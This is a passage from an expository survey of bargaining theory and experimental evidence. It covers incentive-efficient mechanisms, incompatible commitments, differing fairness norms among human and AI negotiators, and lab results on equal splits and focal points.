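It seems unfair to call a procedure inefficient for missing some worthwhile trades if no procedure can achieve them all. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, explains another standard with a small example. An object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $100 or $20 to the buyer, with equal probability. The $0 seller and the $100 buyer are called eager, and the $80 seller and the $20 buyer reluctant. A sale is worthwhile unless both traders are reluctant.

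Suppose a mediator sets the price halfway between the reported values. An eager seller who reports honestly earns $10 or $50, for an average of $30. By claiming to be reluctant, the same seller would get $90 half the time, for an average of $45, so honesty is not an equilibrium.

The mediator has to block some good sales to make honesty worthwhile. In the first plan below, two eager traders trade at $50. If only one is eager, the price equals the reluctant trader's value, so the eager trader would make $20, but the mediator allows the sale only five times out of six. An eager trader then expects to make $33.33 on average, whether or not they lie. In the other two plans, reluctant traders get a better price, and the mediator has to block more sales.

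| Eager trader's profit from a sale to or by a reluctant one | Chance of that sale | Eager trader expects | Reluctant trader expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5/6 | $33.33 | $0 |
| $10 | 5/8 | $28.13 | $3.13 |
| $0 | 1/2 | $25.00 | $5.00 |

Someone who knew both traders' values would see that the blocked sales were worthwhile. But if the traders could always reverse the mediator's decision, they would again gain by pretending to be reluctant. Myerson calls a plan incentive-efficient if no other plan that gives the traders a reason to be honest is better for everyone.

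Which plans meet this standard depends on whether the traders compare them before or after learning their values. Before, both prefer the first plan, which gives each of them $16.67 on average. Afterwards, a reluctant trader prefers the last plan, so all three are incentive-efficient. Myerson's extension of the Nash solution to private information selects the last plan, which has the fewest sales.

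Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, gave an example of an incentive-efficient rule that everyone involved might reject in favour of another. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, notes that agents can reach an incentive-efficient outcome if they agree on the procedure before they learn their private information, but may face further limits if they agree on it afterwards.

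### When the theorem does not apply

Private information need not prevent a trade that everyone knows is worthwhile. For example, if the piano were worth at most 0.4 to Erika and at least 0.6 to Peter, both would always gain from trading at a fixed price of 0.5.

A fixed price can also work if there are gaps between the possible values. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, an object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer. They should trade only if the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and at a price of 2 they trade exactly then. But the theorem applies again if every value in between has even a small probability density.

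Who initially owns the object also matters. Suppose that in Myerson's example the object starts with the person who values it at $20 or $100. It should change hands only if it is worth $20 to its owner and $80 to the other person, and a fixed price of $50 achieves this. So when the parties have private information, initial property rights can determine whether an efficient outcome is possible. Myerson treats the need to reward honesty as one source of the transaction costs in Coase's theory.

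With two different assets, whether efficient trade is possible depends on who owns them and whether they are worth more together or separately. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, found that efficient trade is possible for some probabilities if the assets are worth more together and each agent owns one. Each agent may then be willing to pay more for the other's asset than the other would accept for it. Efficient trade can also be possible if the assets are worth less together and one agent owns both. It is impossible in the other two cases.

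An outside subsidy would solve the problem, and for the piano it would have to average at least 1/6. Erika and Peter could also sign a binding contract before either learned what the piano was worth to them. Each would expect to gain from efficient trade at that point, but if Peter already knew his value was low, he might expect to lose and refuse to sign.

The loss is small when there are many traders. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes Preston McAfee's 1992 method, which works out which buyers and sellers should trade, leaves out the pair with the least to gain if necessary, and uses the excluded bids to set the price for everyone else. Each trader then does best by bidding honestly, whatever the others do, and the market loses at most one low-value trade.

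### Incompatible commitments

Agents who know everything about each other's values can still fail to agree if they give up the freedom to change their demands. Schelling considered someone who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. Like the bargainer in Usher's example, the buyer could commit himself through a third party, by betting $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller then has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Union leaders may commit themselves in a similar way by persuading their members that any raise below a certain amount would be a failure, since they then cannot accept less without losing their positions.

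The seller could respond by paying the third party to cancel the bet, so the commitment is strongest when the third party is hard to reach.

Each side wants to commit itself first, so both may commit at once. Schelling imagines people who negotiate by letter in a culture where the words "cross my heart" make an offer binding. A buyer might sign an offer of $16,000 while the seller's demand for $19,000 was already in the post. They then couldn't trade, although both would have preferred any price between the two to no sale. Someone who cannot receive letters has an advantage if the other side knows this, because no message can deter them from committing.

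The efficiency argument requires a deal that both sides can change together. These two have each made a promise that neither can cancel.

People are often unsure whether a commitment will hold. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, studied a game in which two people make demands before they know how large the penalty for backing down will be. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, gives a simpler version. Two people divide a dollar by announcing demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than a dollar, each person learns privately whether they are stuck with their own demand or can back down without penalty. Someone who backs down accepts what the other offered, and if both back down, they also share whatever is left.

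Suppose each person has a 20 percent chance of being stuck. If the other person demands 50 cents, you could demand 50 as well and be sure of getting it. But consider demanding 60:

| Who is stuck | Probability | You get |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4% | 0 |
| Only you | 16% | 60 cents |
| Only the other person | 16% | 50 cents |
| Neither | 64% | 55 cents |

You would get 52.8 cents on average, so an even split is not an equilibrium. In one equilibrium, both people demand 60 cents. They fail to agree 4 percent of the time, and each gets 48 cents on average, less than if they had both demanded half.

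If each had an 80 percent chance of being stuck, demanding 60 cents would carry a 64 percent risk of getting nothing, so both could safely settle on an even split. Weak commitments can therefore make conflict harder to avoid than strong ones. In Dutta's version, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement if the chance of being stuck is below one half. Above one half, efficient equilibria can exist, but equilibria with disagreement also exist.

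This result depends on the assumption that backing down carries either no penalty or a prohibitive one. If intermediate penalties are possible, demanding more leaves the other person with less to gain by backing down, so they are more likely to hold out. Dutta shows that this can eliminate disagreement if both people face the same penalty and observe it almost exactly.

Commitments may also wear off. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models two negotiators who begin with incompatible commitments and wait until one of these lapses. They eventually agree, but they lose value through the delay. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the deal is.

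### Different ideas of fairness

Even without binding commitments, each agent has to guess how much the other will insist on. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, argues that bargaining is fundamentally a problem of coordinating expectations, and notes that 8 to 33 percent of laboratory negotiations failed even though both sides knew which deals were feasible. The agents could base their expectations on a shared idea of fairness, but their ideas of fairness may differ.

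Negotiators can miss every efficient deal because they use different rules to choose among them, a problem that *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) calls normative disagreement. The paper considers companies that separately train AI systems to negotiate for them, each with its own rule for judging which outcome is best overall. Suppose two agents must choose the same plan or get nothing, and that plan A is worth (4, 1) and plan B (2, 2). Plan A has the largest total, while plan B is better for whoever gets less. Tossing a coin between them is worth (3, 1.5) on average, which has the largest product. If one agent insists on A and the other on B, they get nothing, even though each is following a respectable principle.

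The disagreement would disappear if the problem were symmetric. In the earlier example of two people choosing a time to meet, one slot was worth (3, 1) and another (1, 3). Any rule that treats both people the same would allow a coin toss between the two slots.

Impartiality also rules out some demands in lopsided problems. If the choice is between (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial rule can favour the second. Such a rule must rank (15, 10) equally with its reverse, (10, 15), which is better for both agents than (1, 11). But impartiality cannot settle the choice between plans A and B. It also cannot reconcile Bill's and Jack's demands if Bill insists on the Nash solution and Jack on equal gains, because Bill then demands 12 and Jack 6.75, and no feasible deal gives them both.

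Each man is turning down deals that are better for him than no deal, which the efficiency argument assumed he would not do.

Stastny and colleagues suggest that agents should be able to follow several principles, so that two agents can agree whenever there is a principle both accept. They also recommend checking whether the other side is merely following a different principle before punishing it for cheating. An agent that accepts more principles fails to agree less often, but a stubborn opponent can exploit it more easily. For example, if the first agent would accept either plan and the second accepts only B, they will end up with B.

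### Accepting an unfair deal without rewarding unfairness

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes a compromise between giving in and walking away. You accept a deal you consider unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal you consider fair.

His example is a prisoner's dilemma with four rounds. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Cooperating throughout gives (12, 12), and defecting throughout gives (8, 8).

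Suppose the other player insists on defecting once while you always cooperate, which gives you 9 and them 14. You would get 1 more than with no deal, but Yudkowsky thinks you should refuse, because otherwise everyone who could predict your behaviour would offer you only this deal.

Suppose the other player sincerely believes that the fair result is (11, 13). If you accepted that, people would have a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favour themselves. But you can safely accept (10, 11). Each of you then gets less than you would have under the other's idea of fairness (10 instead of 11 for you, 11 instead of 12 for the other player), so neither of you gains by disagreeing.

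In practice, each side could prepare a list of deals that starts with the one it considers fair. Each later deal is less fair to the side that wrote the list and slightly worse for the other side. Yudkowsky's example is (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The agents then look for a deal that both can accept. Both do worse than under either side's idea of a fair deal. At (10, 11), the total is 21 instead of 24, which is still more than the 16 they would get without a deal.

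In the comments on the post, Stuart Armstrong suggests a less wasteful version, in which each agent gets what the other considers fair for them. Jack considers 6.75 fair for Bill, and Bill considers 5 fair for Jack, so the deal is worth (6.75, 5). Neither man can increase his gain by exaggerating.

However, neither man loses by exaggerating. If Jack claimed that (6, 7) was fair, he would still get 5 and Bill would get only 6. A commenter objects that this lets each agent hurt the other without losing anything, and that some would do so. Yudkowsky's version avoids this with a small penalty. Suppose that for each unit a man falls short of his fair gain, he requires the other to get 0.1 units less than he considers fair for him. The deal then gives Bill about 6.52 and Jack about 4.45. If Jack claimed that (6, 7) was fair, his gain would fall to 4.37.

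The right size for the penalty depends on whom the agents expect to meet. Yudkowsky notes in the discussion that if some people accept unfair deals, others can gain by exaggerating to them, so the penalty from everyone else has to be large enough to outweigh that gain. But a larger penalty also wastes more when two people sincerely disagree about what is fair.

The proposal can greatly reduce the loss from a small disagreement about fairness, but it does not get negotiators to the Pareto frontier. At (6.52, 4.45), Bill and Jack would both still do better by moving to (12, 5). But if they always recovered the lost gains afterwards, they might again gain by exaggerating. Yudkowsky also assumes a notion of fairness without trying to say what it should be.

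### Would better reasoning make demands compatible?

Conflict can result even when each agent does what is best given its beliefs, as with the two assistants that insisted on different time slots. DiGiovanni (2023) makes this point in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, replying to people who expect highly rational agents to avoid these failures because conflict is bad for everyone involved.

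Decision theory offers one argument for optimism. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best effects. Under some alternatives, it also considers what its choice implies about others who reason the same way. Such an agent cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself because the copy will do the same. Perhaps two such agents could each make a fair demand, confident that the other would too.

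DiGiovanni answers that agents who share a decision theory may still have different beliefs about whom they are facing, notice different evidence, or simplify the problem in different ways. They may also have learned to bargain against different opponents. An agent can then infer little about what the other will do from its own decision to be fair.

The first agent has made its demand independent of the other's so that nobody can exploit it. The other agent might still respond to a fair demand by making a compatible one, but it has the same reason to ignore the first agent's demand. If both ignore each other's demands, they are back in the game of chicken.

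DiGiovanni also doubts that everyone would adopt Yudkowsky's scheme. Suppose Jack is confident that Bill will back down if the alternative is no deal. If Jack joins the scheme, Bill no longer has to fear ending up with no deal and may demand more, so Jack may prefer to stay out. Bill could promise not to demand more if Jack joins, but it would be hard to prove what he would have demanded otherwise.

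A commenter on the post, interstice, argues that agents who follow causal decision theory would either see the advantage of committing to act like the other kind of agent or lose out to agents of that kind. DiGiovanni agrees that such commitments can help if others see them and respond. The commitments do not help against an opponent who has chosen a demand without seeing them.

The commenter adds that agents can have other reasons to moderate their demands. An agent might inspect the other's program and find that it refuses high demands, or learn from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair deals. DiGiovanni considers both possibilities important. But an agent could use the same reasoning to commit itself to a high demand and expect the other to adjust. And if some agents are already committed to high demands, insisting on a fair share with every agent is risky too.

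The commenter also asks why people should work on these problems when future AI systems will be better at solving them. DiGiovanni replies that early systems may have to make such commitments before they are good at reasoning about them, and that their developers may make bad choices that are hard to undo.

How often demands clash therefore depends on what agents believe about each other. DiGiovanni expects capable agents to generally avoid catastrophic conflict, because more kinds of opponents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. If two people are dividing a dollar and everyone accepts an even split, demanding 60 cents earns more on average only if more than five sixths of people would accept 40.

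## Which deals do people reach when they bargain freely?

In a typical bargaining experiment, two strangers have a few minutes to agree on how to share something valuable, and get little or nothing if they fail. They can exchange whatever offers and messages they like, so the rules favour neither of them. Most pairs reach a deal, often one that gives both people the same amount of money. But people sometimes disagree about what should be equal, which can prevent a deal.

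### Equal money or equal chances

*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes a 1975 experiment in which Nydegger and Owen asked 30 pairs of students to bargain face to face. Ten pairs divided a dollar, and all ten split it equally. Another ten divided a dollar under a rule that one member of each pair could get no more than 60 cents. These pairs also split it equally, as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires.

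Each of the last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth 1 cent to one person and 2 cents to the other. Scale invariance requires each person to get 30 chips, as they presumably would if the chips were worth the same to both. All ten pairs instead gave 40 chips to the person whose chips were worth less, so that both people got 40 cents.

Bargaining theory is about utilities, though, and a person's utility may not be proportional to money. Roth and Malouf avoided this problem in 1979 by having people bargain over 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave a player a 1 percent chance of winning that player's own prize, so someone with 40 tickets had a 40 percent chance of winning the prize and otherwise got nothing. Since each player could only win the prize or get nothing, we can set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of the prize at 1. Forty tickets then have a utility of 0.4, whatever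 the player's attitude to risk.

A larger prize changes only the unit of a player's utility, so the Nash solution gives each player 50 tickets whatever the prizes are. Whether the players know each other's prizes should not matter either, because this does not change the feasible set.

In one of the games, the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. When the players knew only their own prizes, they divided the tickets almost equally. When they knew both prizes, the player with the smaller one got about 35 more tickets than the other on average. A difference of 50 would have given them equal expected winnings, since a 75 percent chance of $1.25 is worth as much on average as a 25 percent chance of $3.75. So knowing each other's prizes, which should make no difference according to the theory, moved the average deal more than halfway from equal chances to equal expected winnings.

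One possible explanation is that players who knew both prizes could use arguments that the others could not. Roth, Malouf and Murnighan tested this in 1981 by stating the prizes in chips. Some players knew how many chips the other's prize contained, but not what those chips were worth. They could have argued for equal winnings in chips, as the earlier players had for equal winnings in money. But *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reports that they divided the tickets about equally. Having the argument was not enough, because people did not find it persuasive when it was about chips.

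In *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982), one player could win $20 and the other $5. The deal depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes, which makes sense because that player gains from arguing for equal payouts. Pairs more often failed to agree when the players were unsure what each other knew. Even then, their behaviour was very close to an equilibrium, so the effect of information is hard to dismiss as a mistake by the players.

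Scale invariance can fail even when people don't know what a deal is worth to each other. In another experiment by Roth and Malouf, some pairs divided 100 chips. In a different game, the first player gave up two chips for each extra chip the second received, so the first could get at most 150 chips and the second at most 75. If people would take 50 chips each in the simpler game, scale invariance requires 75 and 37.5 in the other. But players who did not know the value of each other's chips still tended to take 50 each, equalizing the number of chips, which both could see.

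### Expectations and focal points

When both players know the prizes, an equal division of the tickets and equal expected winnings are both focal points, deals that people expect because they stand out. If each player holds out for a different one, they get nothing. In *Using Machine Learning to understand Bargaining Experiments*, Camerer, Chen and colleagues (2019) put the rate of disagreement in Roth's experiments at 10 to 20 percent, although in theory there should have been none. They suspect that the players differed over which focal points were acceptable. In Roth and Malouf's games with chips, only 7 of 184 (about 4 percent) ended without a deal.

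In *Disagreement in Bargaining*, Malouf and Roth (1981) tested whether a numerical measure of how much the players' interests conflict could predict the results of bargaining. The measure predicted how long players took to agree, but not how often they failed to agree.

Roth and Schoumaker suspected that the deal depended on what each player expected the other to accept. In their game, each player first demands a number of tickets. If the demands are incompatible, each player chooses, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold out by repeating the demand or give way by accepting what the other has offered. Suppose one player demands 50 tickets and the other 80. The first can get 20 by giving way, so he should hold out only if the chance that the other will hold out is below 60 percent. The second can get 50 by giving way, so he should hold out only if that chance is below 37.5 percent.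 Each player's best choice therefore depends on beliefs that the rules and the prizes do not determine.

To change these beliefs, the experimenters had participants play 25 games, for prizes of $40 and $10. Some participants unknowingly played the first 15 games against a computer. For one group, the computer steered the results towards 20 tickets for the $40 player and 80 for the $10 player, which gives each player expected winnings of $8. For another group, it steered the results towards 50 tickets each. A third group played against each other from the start. In the last ten games, everybody played against members of their own group and could see how each opponent had done in games 11 to 15.

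| First 15 games | Average tickets for the $40 player | Average tickets for the $10 player | Games without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer favoured equal winnings | 27.3 | 69.5 | 9 of 50 |
| No computer | 43.2 | 55.7 | 15 of 50 |
| Computer favoured equal tickets | 49.7 | 50.2 | 9 of 50 |

The averages cover the last ten games and leave out those without a deal. All three groups were playing the same game in those rounds, but the differences between them did not fade. Players who expected a certain division kept meeting opponents who expected it too. Each group had only ten members, and the difference in how often they failed to reach a deal could be due to chance. But the divisions differed far more than chance would explain.

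The popularity of equal division is harder to explain. In ultimatum experiments, people offer much more than theory predicts. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reports that offers often average 40 to 50 percent of the money, that an equal split is often the most common offer, and that people often reject offers below 20 percent. People may choose an equal split because it stands out, but they may also dislike inequality, resent an unkind offer, feel guilty about making one, or follow a social norm.

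Features that don't affect anyone's payoff provide a cleaner test of focal points. In a 1992 experiment by Mehta and others, two players received four cards each from a pack of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, which the players could share if their demands were compatible. When each had two aces, 95 percent of them demanded £5. When one player had three aces and the other had one, only about half did. A third of those with one ace demanded £2.50, but only 12 percent of those with three demanded the matching £7.50, while 24 percent made the more cautious demand of £6. The number of aces players held affected what they demanded, even though an ace was worthless without the other three.

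Such cues may stop working when the players' interests conflict even slightly. In 2008, Crawford and others asked pairs to choose between options labelled X and Y without communicating, and paid them only if they chose the same one. When both options paid $5 to each player, 76 percent chose X, so two randomly chosen players would have matched 64 percent of the time. When the experimenters added 10 cents to one player's payoff for X and to the other player's payoff for Y, the expected rate of matching fell to 38 percent, below the 50 percent expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

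### Dividing 150 hens

Navarro and Veszteg (2020) test the bargaining solutions most directly, in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*. They paid 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, nearly all students, to run imaginary chicken farms. In each round, two farmers had five minutes to divide 150 hens, and could chat, make and withdraw offers, or leave. Each hen laid one or two eggs, depending on the farm, and each egg earned its owner one coin (a euro cent or a yen). If the farmers didn't agree, each got a fixed number of hens. Each farmer could see all these details of the other's farm.

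The participants changed partners after every round and faced up to 12 different situations. Overall, 86 percent of pairs reached a deal, and 99 percent of the deals left no hens over. Agreement ranged from 77 percent in the hardest situation to 99 percent in the easiest. On average, a deal took two and a half minutes, three or four offers, and five messages.

When the farms were identical, 94 of the 105 pairs divided the hens equally, as symmetry requires. In another situation, one farmer's hens laid two eggs each and the other's laid one, and each farmer would get 30 hens without a deal. Scale invariance still requires 75 hens each. Only 15 of the 92 deals divided them equally, while 59 gave 100 hens to the farmer with the less productive hens and 50 to the other, so that each earned 100 coins.

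A conflict arises when one farmer could earn more than an equal share without a deal. In one such situation, the first farmer's hens lay two eggs and the second's lay one. Without a deal, the first gets 90 hens and the second 30, so they earn 180 and 30 coins. The rules then recommend very different deals:

| Rule | Hens for each farmer | Coins for each farmer | Deals, out of 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
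| Equal division | 50 and 100 | 100 and 100 | 20 |
| Deal-me-out | 90 and 60 | 180 and 60 | 13 |
| Egalitarian (equal gains) | 100 and 50 | 200 and 50 | 16 |
| Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky | 105 and 45 | 210 and 45 | 1 |

Deal-me-out divides the money equally unless one farmer would do better without a deal, in which case that farmer gets just enough to stay.

The equal division is surprising because the first farmer earns 80 coins less from it than from walking away. Nash and most later theorists assumed that nobody would accept such a deal. Farmers agreed to equal division less often when it cost the better-placed farmer more. It accounted for 32 percent of the deals when the cost was a sixth of that farmer's no-deal income, about 19 percent when it was 44 percent, and none when it was 62 percent.

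In 64 percent of the pairs that failed to agree, the farmer with the worse no-deal outcome refused to earn less than the other, even when an offer was better than no deal. Navarro and Veszteg suggest that some people refuse unequal offers to show that they too have a veto, or to avoid ending up with less than the other person. Pairs were more likely to agree if their opening offers were generous.

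The table below ranks the rules over all 12 situations. It shows how often each rule exactly matched a deal and roughly how many hens, on average, would have to be moved to turn the deal into the one the rule recommends. The matches add up to more than 100 percent because rules sometimes recommend the same deal.

| Rule | Exact matches | Average error in hens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 45.5% | 15 |
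| Deal-me-out | 43.0% | 8 |
| Nash | 27.7% | 12 |
| Egalitarian | 24.4% | 11 |
| Proportional to no-deal incomes | 19.3% | 16 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 12.7% | 12 |

Equal division matches the most deals exactly, but it has one of the largest average errors because it can be far off when it is wrong. Deal-me-out matches nearly as many deals exactly and has the smallest average error. The two rules agree when equal division leaves neither farmer worse off than no deal. Otherwise, the deals usually favour the farmer with the better no-deal outcome, but by less than Nash's theory predicts.

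The Nash solution gives a farmer half a hen more for each extra hen in their no-deal outcome when there are no taxes. In the experiment, the effect was usually only about a tenth of a hen, although it was larger when equality conflicted with the no-deal outcome. These calculations treat money as utility, but only about a euro was at stake in each round, so risk aversion is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

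The experiment also gives little evidence that people differ in personal bargaining power. Since each person bargained with many partners, Navarro and Veszteg could estimate how many extra hens each tended to get regardless of the situation. An advantage of more than 10 hens out of 150 was extremely rare. They repeated the experiment with 84 other people, using tokens instead of hens, and got much the same results.

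In a later experiment, Navarro and Veszteg (2025, *On welfarism and scale invariance*) varied what the bargainers knew about each other. In general, moving the zero of a person's scale did not affect the deal, but changing the unit did. Scale invariance held, however, when the relevant information was private. This agrees with Roth and Malouf's first experiment with lottery tickets, where the prizes affected the division only if the players knew them, since players need to know the prizes to equalise their winnings.

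### When equality costs money

When people divide a fixed sum of money, an equal split wastes nothing. In *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018) studied bargaining in which an equal split can be wasteful. They gave 112 people at the University of East Anglia 22 bargaining problems, with a new random partner each time. Each pair had two minutes to choose one of two or three contracts, which specified how many points each person would get. The partners could chat, but they got nothing unless both clicked on the same contract.

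For example, an equal contract worth (40, 40) is inefficient if the alternative is (50, 80). If the alternative is (30, 80), the equal contract is efficient but has a smaller total. People strongly tended to avoid equal contracts that were inefficient. Roth and Malouf had found something similar with lottery tickets. In one of their games, one player could have at most 60 tickets and the other at most 30, and neither limit depended on what the other player got. Of 19 pairs, 17 agreed on 60 and 30, and one agreed on 30 each.

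Nearly everybody chose the equal contract when it was efficient and had the largest total payoff. When it was efficient but had a smaller total than an unequal contract, fewer pairs chose it as its total fell, and in some problems more than half of the pairs chose an unequal contract. Raising the larger payoff in the unequal contracts made people more willing to accept them, even though it made the contracts more unequal. Galeotti and colleagues conclude that people cared more about increasing their own payoff, and perhaps the other person's, than about equality.

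In some problems, two unequal contracts mirrored each other, and each person preferred a different one. Many pairs then played rock-paper-scissors in the chat to choose between them. The loser could still have refused to click on the winner's contract but almost never did. Theorists use lotteries like this to fill the gaps in the feasible set, and people arranged them without any help. But they hardly ever used a lottery to choose between an equal contract and a single unequal one, so they seem to have accepted lotteries only when their positions were symmetrical.

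Pairs also chose the equal contract more often when there were two unequal contracts than when there was one. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which implies that a pair that would choose the equal contract should still choose it after an unequal one is removed. But the equal contract is a compromise when there are two unequal contracts, one favouring each person, whereas with only one unequal contract, it is the better option for one person and the worse option for the other.

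Nydegger and Owen had earlier found support for the axiom by having people divide a dollar, where the equal split also has the largest total. Galeotti and colleagues consider this a weak test, because the equal split is so attractive that removing other deals could hardly change what people choose.

The experiment with hens supported the axiom under more varied conditions. Some farmers had to pay a heavy tax on income above a certain limit, which removed the deals that were best for them but not the ones that pairs usually made. The taxes had almost no effect on which deals pairs made. In some situations, equality did reduce the total, so the criticism of Nydegger and Owen does not fully apply.

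The two results are compatible. The taxes left many possible deals on both sides of the usual deal, so the usual deal was still a compromise. But removing one of three contracts can turn the compromise into one person's favourite of the two that remain. Independence may therefore be a good approximation when there are many possible deals, and a poor one when there are only two or three.

### Hidden information

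Erika and Peter each know only what the piano is worth to themselves, and in theory no procedure can ensure that they make every worthwhile trade. In experiments where both sides' values are private, according to Camerer and colleagues, people who can talk or exchange messages typically miss fewer worthwhile trades than the theory predicts. When people cannot talk and can make only one offer each, they miss more of these trades, and the theory's main predictions hold surprisingly well. Talking may help because people reveal more of their private information than is in their selfish interest, as they did in related experiments.

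Other experiments hide information from only one side. In Camerer and colleagues' design, two players have 10 seconds to divide an amount between $1 and $6 that only one of them knows. They bargain over a fixed payment to the uninformed player, and the informed player keeps the rest. In theory, pairs fail to agree more often when the amount is small, because otherwise the informed player would always pretend it was small.

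Suppose the amount is $2. In one equilibrium, an informed player who says so pays $1 and keeps $1 if the two players agree, which happens 60 percent of the time. An informed player who claims that the amount is $1 would pay only 50 cents and keep $1.50, but the two would agree only 40 percent of the time. The informed player gets 60 cents on average either way, and so has no reason to lie.

Earlier experiments by Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher, which used two possible amounts, broadly matched such predictions. Camerer and colleagues found that a statistical model could predict failures to reach a deal about as accurately from the course of the bargaining alone as from the amount at stake.

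### Negotiations over several issues

If both farmers want more hens, any deal that leaves none over is efficient, and they can check this by adding up their shares. Efficiency is harder to reach when people negotiate over several issues at once, because they also have to find out which issues matter more to whom.

People often fail to reach Pareto-efficient deals. *Rational Agents, Contract Curves, and Inefficient Compromises Report* (Kersten and Noronha, 1997) reviews several studies in which most pairs missed the frontier. In an experiment by Weingart, Hyder and Prietula, only about 10 percent of 90 pairs reached an efficient deal. In another study, six professionals, some of whom negotiated for a living, also reached inefficient deals more often than not. In a third, students often missed the frontier even with software to help them, and they did not want to switch to an efficient deal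 when the experimenters showed them one.

The barter shows that a reasonable compromise can leave both sides with much less than they could have had. If Bill and Jack tossed a coin for each of the nine goods, their expected gains would be (5, 2), less than half of what each would gain from the swap worth (12, 5). To find that swap, they would have to compare how much each of them values each good, and both have reasons to hide their valuations.

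Kersten and Noronha illustrate the difficulty with an invented negotiation between a union and management over salary and the number of units workers must produce to earn a bonus. The two sides move closer on both issues and settle near the middle. An analyst then proposes a deal that should be better for both, but neither side can say exactly how many units a given rise in salary is worth. After some discussion, they keep their original deal.

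Even people who know what they want may have reasons to stop bargaining. Reopening the talks might put what they have already won at risk, and they might have better uses for their time. Kersten and Noronha suggest that the students saw no reason to continue once they had finished the exercise. If we count the risk and the time, some of these deals were not really inefficient. Counting such drawbacks can also make the Coase theorem true by definition, but here they are at least plausible, since the students had little to gain from a better deal in an exercise.

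The share of pairs that reach the frontier also does not measure how much the other pairs lose. Bill and Jack would count as a failure whether they stopped at (10, 4) or at (5, 2).

Results were more encouraging in a more recent experiment, reported in *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2024). People had to agree on prices and on which issues to include in a deal. They often settled on the efficient set of issues despite lacking information about individual issues, but this depended heavily on being able to combine several issues in one package. Successful pairs tended to take turns making offers, each time meeting the other's latest demand halfway.

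More information made agreement more likely when there was little to gain, but could make it less likely when there was a lot to gain, because people then took more risks and had conflicting ideas of fairness. So knowing more about each other can help people find Pareto-efficient deals but make it harder for them to agree on one.

### Would ideally rational agents do the same?

Rational people need not be selfish. A farmer who accepts 100 coins instead of leaving with 180 may dislike inequality, in which case the deal is better for that farmer than no deal. Using lottery tickets as payoffs allows for different attitudes to risk, but not for concern about what the other player wins. The experiments therefore test bargaining theory together with the assumption that people care only about their own payoffs, and we cannot tell from them which of the two is wrong. Rational agents who did not care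 about equality would not have this reason to choose an equal deal.

We can also infer little about such agents from the failures in bargaining over several issues. Students with limited time and attention may miss a better deal that an agent with perfect knowledge and unlimited patience would find. But better reasoning alone would not prevent failures caused by hidden information or incompatible demands, which the theory already allows for.

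The role of expectations is more likely to carry over. A player who is confident that the other will hold out for 80 tickets does best to accept 20, however rational both of them are. Roth and Schoumaker conclude that a theory of bargaining may have to treat some of the players' expectations as part of their culture, to be observed rather than derived from the game. Their experiment does not show which expectations ideally rational agents would start with, or whether two such agents would start with the same ones. If a $40 player who had learned to expect 50 tickets met a $10 player who had learned to expect 80, both could have good evidence for holding out, and if both did, they would get nothing.

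## What can be predicted without knowing how the agents will bargain?

An observer may know what Bill and Jack own, what they value and what happens without a deal, but not who will make the offers, how patient each man is or what he considers fair. The observer can still predict much of the deal by assuming only that they will reach an efficient one that neither would refuse.

### What follows from the values alone

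Bill's gain can be anywhere from 0 to 18 in the bargaining range, but the exchange rate varies only from 1 to 4, so Jack always gets the book and Bill always gets the pen. This prediction depends on the deal being efficient, because both men would also gain from swapping just the whip for the toy. Bill would gain 2 and Jack 1, but Bill would keep the book and Jack the pen.

An efficient deal applies the same rate to every good, so an observer who knows one term of the deal can infer others. Suppose the observer learns only who got the ball. If Bill has it, the rate is at most 2, so Bill also has the knife, box, toy and pen. If Jack has it, the rate is at least 2, so Jack also has the book, whip, bat and hat. If the observer finds that Jack has the ball and the pen while Bill has the whip, either the deal is inefficient or the observer has misjudged someone's values.

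Each man therefore gets his way on the goods he values most compared with how much the other man values them. Changing the units of their utilities would not affect this.

Bill and Jack need a lottery for at most one good, and only if its cut-off equals the rate. Every other good goes to one man outright. So when the values of the issues add up, an efficient compromise looks like a package in which each side wins some issues completely. If two negotiators meet halfway on every issue, their deal is probably not Pareto-efficient. The exception is when half of something is worth much more than half the value of the whole, as with food for two hungry people.

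### The middle of the range

At each end of the range, one man gets all the gains, as he would by giving the other an ultimatum. Most of the other rules give a deal in between. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian deals all lie between (14, 4) and (6, 7), even if Bill can threaten to ruin Jack's hat.

Throughout this stretch, Jack gets the book, whip, bat and hat, and Bill gets the pen, toy and box. Only the other two goods, the ball and the knife, can go to either man, and Jack has no chance of getting the knife unless he is certain to get the ball.

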